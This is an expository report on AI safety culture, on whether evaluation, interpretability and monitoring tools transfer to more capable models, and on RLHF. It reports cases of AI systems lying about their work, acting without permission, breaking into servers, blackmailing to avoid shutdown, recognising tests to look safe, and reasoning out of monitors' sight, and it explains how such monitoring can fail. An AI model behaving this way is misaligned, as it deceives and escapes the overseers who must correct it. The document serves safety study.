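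Both theories concern organisations, not machines. Leveson argues that reliable parts do not make a system safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) illustrates this with a crime-prediction model that engineers have carefully corrected for bias. If the police who use it are biased, they will still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already over-police.

### Safety climate and accident rates

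Psychologists have tried to measure safety culture with questionnaires. They ask workers questions such as how much their managers care about safety and whether people follow the rules when work is busy. They call the result the safety climate, meaning how much priority workers think their organisation gives to safety, and compare it with the number of accidents.

In *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (2006), Clarke pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.2 between safety climate and accidents. Christian, Bradley and colleagues, in *Workplace Safety* (2009), found about −0.4 when researchers averaged the answers of a whole work group, but a much weaker link for one person's own perceptions. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accidents that safety climate accounts for, roughly 4% and 16%. The effect is modest, but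 improving the climate is still worthwhile for a company that can do it cheaply.

Injuries may also affect safety climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. This makes sense, because workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt will probably rate their managers lower. The link between climate and later injuries also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, which is discouraging for anyone who wants culture to last until advanced AI arrives. The most robust predictor of injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety.

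These studies mostly count injuries such as cuts and falls, because catastrophes are too rare for statistics. But injuries can fall without catastrophes becoming less likely. BP's injury figures were improving before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. Factory workers also have a personal reason to report hazards, since they are the ones who get hurt. If an AI researcher overlooks a dangerous result, any harm will usually fall on strangers.

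In the measured evidence, fewer workers tend to get hurt where they believe that managers take safety seriously. None of it shows that the same attitude prevents a kind of disaster the organisation has never had.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation offers a more encouraging example. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines' pilots.

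In 1976 the US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names from each report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation was a crime. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports.

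Flying became much safer over the same decades, but nobody knows how much of that is due to reporting. After the Dulles crash, the regulator also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and engines, simulators and radar all improved. Counting reports does not help much, because a rise could mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they have become more willing to admit them. The system's main proven value is finding particular hazards, such as a confusing chart, before they kill someone.

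Aviation also took more than twenty years to make non-punitive reporting a normal part of the job, and nuclear power, shipping, railways and healthcare copied it later. If advanced AI is only a few years away, companies that start now may not finish in time. This is a reason to start with present failures, since a reporting system introduced after the first serious case of misalignment would be far too late.

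*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that reporting could strengthen safety culture across the AI industry in the same way. It suggests, among other things, requiring developers to report the results of safety evaluations, which would expose careless companies to scrutiny and push them to adopt better practices. Pilots' reports work differently because they are confidential, which protects people who admit mistakes and so teaches them to speak up. Compulsory reporting to a regulator puts pressure on the company, and may make its lawyers more careful about what staff write down. AI safety probably needs both kinds of reporting, but only the confidential kind is a good model of how a habit of honesty develops.

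### From small failures to large ones

The simplest reason to expect small failures to prepare people for large ones is that both may have the same causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If the same carelessness causes them all, a company that deals with the harmless accidents will also prevent the major injuries. The near miss at Dulles fits this pattern. But many large accidents have different causes from small ones. For example, a handrail can prevent falls on the stairs, but it doesn't reduce the pressure in a tank.

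In AI, whether everyday safety practice helps with more serious failures depends on the kind of failure engineers work on. A model that misreports a small action to its user might later misreport a large one for the same reason, so engineers who find the cause learn something about dangerous deception. They would learn almost nothing about deception from a model that gives bad advice about medicines because its training data were out of date.

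Habits from everyday safety work might carry over even when a new failure doesn't resemble earlier ones, though someone still has to notice the failure. People who have investigated fifty minor failures know which records to save, whom to call and how to get a release stopped. Their managers have had to choose between a launch date and a fix many times, and staff have seen which they chose.

People can also learn the opposite lesson from frequent small failures. Space Shuttle engineers had openly recorded damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came back safely, NASA became more confident that the damage was acceptable. The night before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off,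 killing all seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to a breach of safety standards because nothing terrible has happened yet.

NASA had plenty of everyday safety practice, so practice alone cannot be enough. Barkett and colleagues explain that pressure to keep to the launch schedule had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past successes as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring fresh evidence of safety for each more capable generation of AI systems. They would also make companies answer safety objections in writing and pass the objections to someone outside the chain of managers who want to ship.

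Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Their own cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, are all famous disasters, which they acknowledge show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Plenty of organisations presumably tolerate small anomalies for years without an accident, and are rarely written about.

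The habits that everyday safety practice builds depend on how an organisation responds to small failures. Engineers who normally fix the cause develop good habits, while those who normally write a memo explaining why the problem is acceptable develop bad ones, even though their company may have just as many safety documents.

### Will a safety culture arise by itself at AI companies?

In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim argues that AI needs a safety culture but will not get one automatically, and that without it most other measures turn into box-ticking. Companies that do not care about safety find ways around audits, much as some car makers cheated on emissions tests. Audits and standards can help people who care about safety do better.

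Manheim thinks that AI lacks most of the conditions that produced safety cultures elsewhere. Those cultures usually depended on agreement about the risks, which AI researchers lack. Safety cultures also grew in places where staff were in danger themselves, whereas the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future and mostly affect other people. Cultures are hard to change once formed, and AI companies have inherited norms from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that want to move fast.

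Manheim's most awkward point for defenders of near-term work is that most AI risks do not lend themselves to routine safety practice. Airlines and nuclear plants maintain their safety cultures with checklists and drills for familiar hazards. Manheim wants AI developers to reinforce theirs in other ways, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), audits and systematic efforts to identify future risks. Since he wrote, the leading companies have made evaluations a routine part of releasing a model, much like a checklist, but they lack a pilot's certainty that skipping an item could be fatal.

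Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are no more optimistic about the technology industry, where they find cultures of "no bad news" and constantly rushed work. They want companies to give safety staff senior positions and to reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. They reject preparing for hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts from how real systems fail. Yet they recommend much the same habits that Manheim wants.

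Even a company with a strong safety culture faces competition, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) predicts that market incentives will push AI developers to spend too little on safety. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A company worth $200 billion cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million. If fixing the model would delay its release and cost $500 million in lost sales, the company does better by releasing it unfixed, although society would gain from the delay. A company that waits may also lose customers to a less careful one, which then has more money to train its next model.

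The US nuclear industry partly escaped this trap. After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors realised that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. A disaster caused by one AI company might also hurt the others. But most American electricity companies were local monopolies at the time, so they lost nothing by helping one another, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.

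In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its own safety measures were good enough. Anthropic may have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the delay lasted weeks. That suggests a company can withstand a short pause, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company had to stop for a year while a rival carried on.

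### Surveys and audits of AI companies

The obvious way to find out whether AI companies have good safety cultures is to survey their staff anonymously every year and publish the answers. No leading company appears to have done this. *Affirmative safety* suggests requiring developers to provide evidence of their safety culture or score well on an independent assessment, but this remains a proposal.

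*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is the closest thing to an audit, but it scored 12 developers only on their published safety policies. Eight of them got 10% or less for risk culture. Anthropic got 50%, largely for committing to regular training in information security, and xAI got 50% for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Scores for encouraging staff to speak up varied widely, and Anthropic and G42, based in Abu Dhabi, arguably made the strongest commitments.

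These scores measure what companies have promised. A company could copy a competitor's good policy in an afternoon, and one with excellent habits might never have written them down. Still, it is easy to promise that staff can raise concerns safely, so it is a bad sign that so few companies had promised much.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left the company in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI was already training its chatbots to refuse harmful requests. If Leike was right, that everyday work had not led the company to prioritize more distant dangers.

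A month later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism". About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Far more people were evidently willing to speak up, but the second letter followed a frightening incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. The people who sign such letters are also not a random sample of staff.

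### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users about what it had or had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, she said.

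OpenAI presented its decision to shelve the model as its safety process working as it should. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), and their managers gave up a product that was nearly ready. NASA, by contrast, went ahead with a launch in 1986 despite a known fault. A much more capable system that lied about its actions and exceeded its authority would be extremely dangerous, and tests designed for today's users had picked up an early form of that problem.

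A sceptic can explain the same decision without mentioning culture, because OpenAI had rules for such cases. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. A company deserves credit for following a rule, especially a burdensome one, but this is weak evidence of what staff would do in a case the rules did not cover.

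Cancelling the model was also a smaller sacrifice than it looked. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so it had plenty to sell. Customers do not want an agent that lies about its work or uses their accounts without permission. The company was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, which had already led it to stop training new models for two weeks (Fortune, 2026).

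Safety and commercial interest roughly aligned in this case, but safety culture matters most when they conflict. The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI's managers would listen to clear test results in September 2026. A much harder test would be a model that customers loved and that passed every evaluation, but that a few researchers distrusted for reasons they could not yet prove.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

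That kind of test depends on researchers being willing to speak. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the time it shelved the model. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each posted a separate account on social media.

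| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or put anything in writing |
| Balesni | Investigating the incident, and preserving the ability to monitor AI | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and the reason was a pretext |
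| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

OpenAI denied punishing the three researchers for their views. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that each of them had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote that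 OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the motive. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. An AI company has good reason to protect confidential information because a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. It may also have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. Someone could be right about safety and still have broken a rule about email.

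The letter also claimed that the dismissals affected the people who stayed. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes the three as writing that abrupt dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". The complaint credits OpenAI with having had an open culture. It could be true even if every dismissal was justified, because employees who do not know which conduct OpenAI punished may decide it is safest to avoid outside evaluators and keep their worries to themselves.

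Aviation dealt with this problem by telling pilots in advance which mistakes they could report without punishment. Without discussing the three cases, OpenAI could similarly explain what its safety staff may tell an outside evaluator and who decides when the answer is unclear.

Nobody has shown publicly whether the dismissals silenced any of the remaining staff. Comparing the number of concerns they raised before and after October would help a little, though a fall could mean fear or fewer problems. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the company would be better, particularly if it asked people whether they had kept quiet about something and why.

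## Do tools built for present models keep working on more capable ones?

Even an engineer who is free to speak up needs evidence of what a model did, and near-term safety work has produced tools for gathering it. Developers and outside evaluators reuse many of these tools on each new model. How much the tools would help against a misaligned system depends on which part of them has to keep working. The software usually keeps working on new models. The measuring methods that run on it work until models change in a way that undermines them. It is hardest to predict whether fixes for particular faults will keep working.

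### The tools and their users

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. To write a test, the user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect records each attempt in full and can run the same test on whichever model the user chooses, so repeating a test on a new model takes little extra work. UK AISI uses Inspect for its own testing, and the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research have adopted it. Apollo specialises in research on models that secretly pursue their own goals, so people already use Inspect to study misalignment.

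Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, automates much of an audit. A researcher briefly describes a situation, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company where it works. One AI model then plays the people involved and invents any documents needed, while the model under test responds over many turns. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic audits its own models this way, and its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists Petri among the tools that quantify common alignment failures.

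Researchers use interpretability tools to examine what happens inside a model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, which open libraries such as TransformerLens can record and alter. People can't understand these numbers by reading them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the original, the description probably captured something real. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the researchers published their code, along with trained versions for popular open models.

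Two leading interpretability teams have recently turned towards near-term work. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. A team with a long-term research programme is now also helping with present failures, which is the reverse of the benefit that defenders of near-term work usually describe.

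Since 2020, the AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm from AI, largely from news stories, and researchers search it for patterns. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious use, in which analysts revise a risk estimate as test results and incidents come in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put the chance that a model has a certain fault at 10%. A model with the fault has a 60% chance of causing a reported incident within a year, and a model without it has a 10% chance of leading to a similar report for some other reason. By Bayes' rule, a report raises the estimate to 40% (0.06 ÷ 0.15), while a year without one lowers it to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.85).

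The calculation goes wrong if a misaligned system hides what it does. Reports are then no more likely with the fault than without it, so a year without reports is not evidence either way, but analysts who kept the old figures would still halve their estimate. Incident databases seem to have contributed much less to the study of misalignment than Inspect or Petri.

### Why software, methods and fixes age differently

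When a chatbot tells someone to stop taking prescribed medicine and the company receives a complaint, its engineers might write a program that replays conversations with a model. They might then collect 200 conversations in which users ask about stopping a medicine, and retrain the chatbot until it handles them well.

The replay program will probably run on next year's model with minor changes, because it only sends text and stores the replies. The 200 conversations are a useful measure only if a model answers them as it would answer a real patient. The retraining altered only one model, so the engineers must repeat it when the company trains a successor, and the same examples may have a different effect.

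Earlier training can change how a fix affects a model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each of two models on documents about a different set of intended values, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A company that reuses last year's alignment data on a new model could therefore get unintended results.

Software needs upkeep too, particularly when models gain new ways to act. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cybersecurity evaluations. The institute had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as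 they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it could resume most of its evaluations. The old set-up had become dangerous, but engineers could repair it in a couple of months without having to develop a new science of testing.

Repairs like this still have to keep up as models improve. UK AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems.

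### Tests that a model can recognise

An evaluation is a poor guide to a model's general behavior if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently, as drivers do when they slow down for a speed camera they can see. Simpler models rarely distinguished a test from ordinary use, so their behavior in tests was a fair sample of their behavior in general.

That assumption has weakened. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) considered such behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice. In setting out research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore, they called for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

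A little algebra shows how badly a test can mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *q* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in a test it recognises. Then:

Measured rate of misbehaviour = *q* × (1 − *r*)

If a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and recognises no tests, testers will see about 20 failures in 1,000 tests. If its successor is just as bad in real tasks but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, they will see about one. The successor will look twenty times safer, and running the same test another 10,000 times would only give a more precise estimate of how often it misbehaves in tests, not in real tasks.

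Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario where the engineer was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the models took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Testers who rely on artificial scenarios may therefore be too reassured by good conduct or too alarmed by bad conduct.

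Interpretability may help keep the method working. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. Auditors who know this can give the result less weight or make the scenario more realistic. The descriptions also became more informative over training in all three Claude models they tried, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, which is an encouraging sign for transfer to more capable models. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to check their main findings with other methods.

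### How far alignment training generalises

The blackmail stemmed from Anthropic's harmlessness training, which had stopped working. Nearly all the training data consisted of ordinary conversations, and none of it showed a model using tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this data had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for agents that act on their own.

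Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on near copies of the test, using about 10,000 transcripts in which a model passed up a chance to do wrong for the sake of its goal. They then measured how often the retrained model misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

The examples worked much better when the model in them also explained its ethical reasoning, which cut the rate to about 3%. But the most efficient data barely resembled the test. In it, a user rather than the AI faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the model gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

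| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Approximate size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in near copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on the three scenarios but behaved differently outside them. Training on near copies of the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score in one of them. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near copies of the test, almost never used blackmail in it, but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude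 Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Training a model on near copies of a test scenario can also make the test less useful, because a good score is then weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A company that uses it to fix every failure its evaluations find could end up with excellent scores and little idea of how its model behaves.

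Other kinds of indirect training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, few of which resembled the test. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which might have erased it. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped slightly, even though the tools were useless for the task.

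These results are the best evidence that a fix for a present-day failure can carry over, but the fix depended on details that another company might miss. When the researchers left out one step, in which Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods perform as models grow. They also say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

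Seven months later, Lindsey was more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues set out to describe techniques that generalised surprisingly well, while Lindsey was describing such efforts in general. Someone who develops a fix today should therefore expect it to be narrow until tests in very different situations suggest otherwise.

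Those tests need to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the neurons of open models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test based only on the models' answers could have missed this. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in other models. The approach needs no extra training or labelled examples, so it should be fairly easy to try on new models.

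In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most existing language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

The method described in *Teaching Claude Why* may be its most lasting contribution. Anthropic's researchers now guess at the cause of a failure, run experiments to check the guess, and judge possible solutions on a test kept out of training. They then apply the chosen fix to a large model and watch for side effects. This method would make sense for a much more capable model if the test still measured what the researchers thought it did.

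### Failures that are easy to measure

AI systems can now do some safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and checked the results on public benchmarks. It repeated these steps to improve the scores while trying to preserve the model's general ability.

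The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The gains held on a benchmark that the AI researchers had not used, in audits with Petri and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks, and the best AI methods beat theirs. Giving the AI researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

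For defenders of near-term work, this is a striking example of an indirect benefit. The people who built benchmarks for privacy violations or flattery were mostly trying to measure faults in current models, and their work now lets AI systems search for fixes with little supervision. Without the benchmarks, these systems would have had no scores to improve. Petri was useful as an independent check on fixes that the systems had tuned to other tests.

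The experiment shows much less about failures that are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks already existed for testing whether a fix worked. They set aside problems such as supervising work that people cannot judge, or finding out what a model knows but does not say. On those problems, an AI researcher could make a mistake, or even cheat, without any human noticing.

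Deception appears in both groups. MASK, a public benchmark for deception, compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. It works well on a model that tells the truth until someone gives it a reason to lie. A model that also lied when asked neutrally would look consistent and could pass. MASK was not built to find this dangerous form of deception, so an AI researcher that raised the score to 100% would not have shown that this form was gone.

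Results on the larger models in the experiment are also limited evidence about future models. The fix transferred to a model 4.7 times larger, but a much more capable model might differ in kind, for example by recognising the benchmark. Small open models were convenient because the researchers could retrain them in half an hour, but they were unlikely to have much of the skill that would make a misaligned system hard to catch.

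### The declining value of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers an unusually simple way to oversee them. Another AI model can read the reasoning, look for signs of an intention to misbehave, and alert a person or block the action. This can be far more effective than watching only what a model does and says, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for written reasoning.)

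Researchers knew early on that chain-of-thought monitoring might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by a large group from AI companies, research organisations and UK AISI, recommended that developers invest in the method but warned that it "may be fragile". The paper also asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it.

UK AISI predicted in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight would erode without intervention, and then tracked them in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were already weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Lindsey gives two examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and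 OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A model that has to write down its working leaves evidence of how it reached a decision, while one that can do the same work internally may leave much less. This change can result from the greater ability that developers want, even if no one designed it and the model doesn't intend to hide anything. Written reasoning is therefore a clear example of a method that lost value because models improved, even though the software that stores, searches and flags their records still works.

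The obvious replacement is to monitor a model's activations, and Lindsey cites the decline as a reason to develop this quickly. But activations are harder to use than written reasoning, because researchers need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and a tool to interpret them. Written reasoning still has some value in the meantime, and researchers have learned a good deal about how models go wrong from years of reading it. They could measure the decline only because they had built ways to measure how well monitoring worked.

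### Whether many tools add up to more safety

If every tool has weaknesses, it makes sense to use several. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether different alignment methods share the same weaknesses.

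The benefit of combining safety methods depends heavily on whether their failures are linked. A single method that fails 1% of the time gives a 1% chance of disaster. If disaster requires every method to fail, ten methods that each fail 10% of the time give a chance of only one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) when they fail independently. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as using just one of them.

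Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as early deception by the model, sudden jumps in ability, and collusion between AI systems. They found that the methods needing few extra resources share nearly all their weaknesses. These methods include RLHF, a variant in which an AI gives the ratings, and training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor. All three rely on work being easier to judge than to do, and on the model generalising safely from its training.

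A combination of two other methods was more promising. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It does not depend on a second AI system, but could fail on a model that became deceptive early in training. Many of the conditions that could make one method fail would not affect the other. But both could fail if the model generalised badly from alignment training, a weakness that Dung and Mai find in six of the seven methods.

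The analysis is theoretical, and some of its details are shaky. For example, Dung and Mai's summary table lists no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to do. But they write in the text that the method may be prone to both. Their general warning is more convincing than any single entry in the table, because methods that rest on the same assumption will fail together if it is false.

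Dung and Mai left out monitoring and evaluations, but the same reasoning applies to them. A model that recognises a benchmark, a Petri audit and a blackmail scenario as tests could pass all three, so they may not be independent checks. Using AI to oversee AI adds to the problem, because an overseer that resembles the model it oversees may have the same blind spots. Petri uses AI models to run and score its audits, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one advanced AI agent to watch another as typical practice.

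Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing examples of good conduct using scores from the model that rated answers for Claude's RLHF training. The results were even worse than with their simpler filter. They think the rating model, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of proper conduct in these dilemmas.

Most real cases lie between full independence and failing together. Suppose there is a probability *c* of some condition that defeats every tool at once, such as a model that recognises all the tests. Otherwise each of *n* tools fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that they all fail is:

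*c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*

If *c* is 5% and *p* is 10% (both invented values), three tools all fail about 5.1% of the time. Using ten tools lowers that only to 5.0%, while halving *c* with three tools would lower it to about 2.6%.

Dung and Mai similarly conclude that research on an unreliable method with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than research on a better one that fails in the same cases as other methods. By this standard, another benchmark for flattery adds little protection against misaligned systems, even if it is useful to today's customers. A rough interpretability tool could add more, as long as it still works on a model that can detect when it is being tested.

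## Does present-day work train the people and skills needed later?

Defenders of near-term safety work expect it to train the people needed to build a tool like that and notice when it stops working. RLHF is the best-documented case, because a researcher who did much of the early work has explained in detail why he did it, and critics have responded.

### How RLHF works

A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers want a helpful answer, but nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, and RLHF relies on these judgments.

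The model first writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, engineers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the real choices as closely as possible.

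The main model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because the main model might otherwise find strange answers that the reward model overrates. The reward model stands in for people, who could never rate all the answers this training needs, and it learns what they approve of, including flattery.

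### Christiano's reasons

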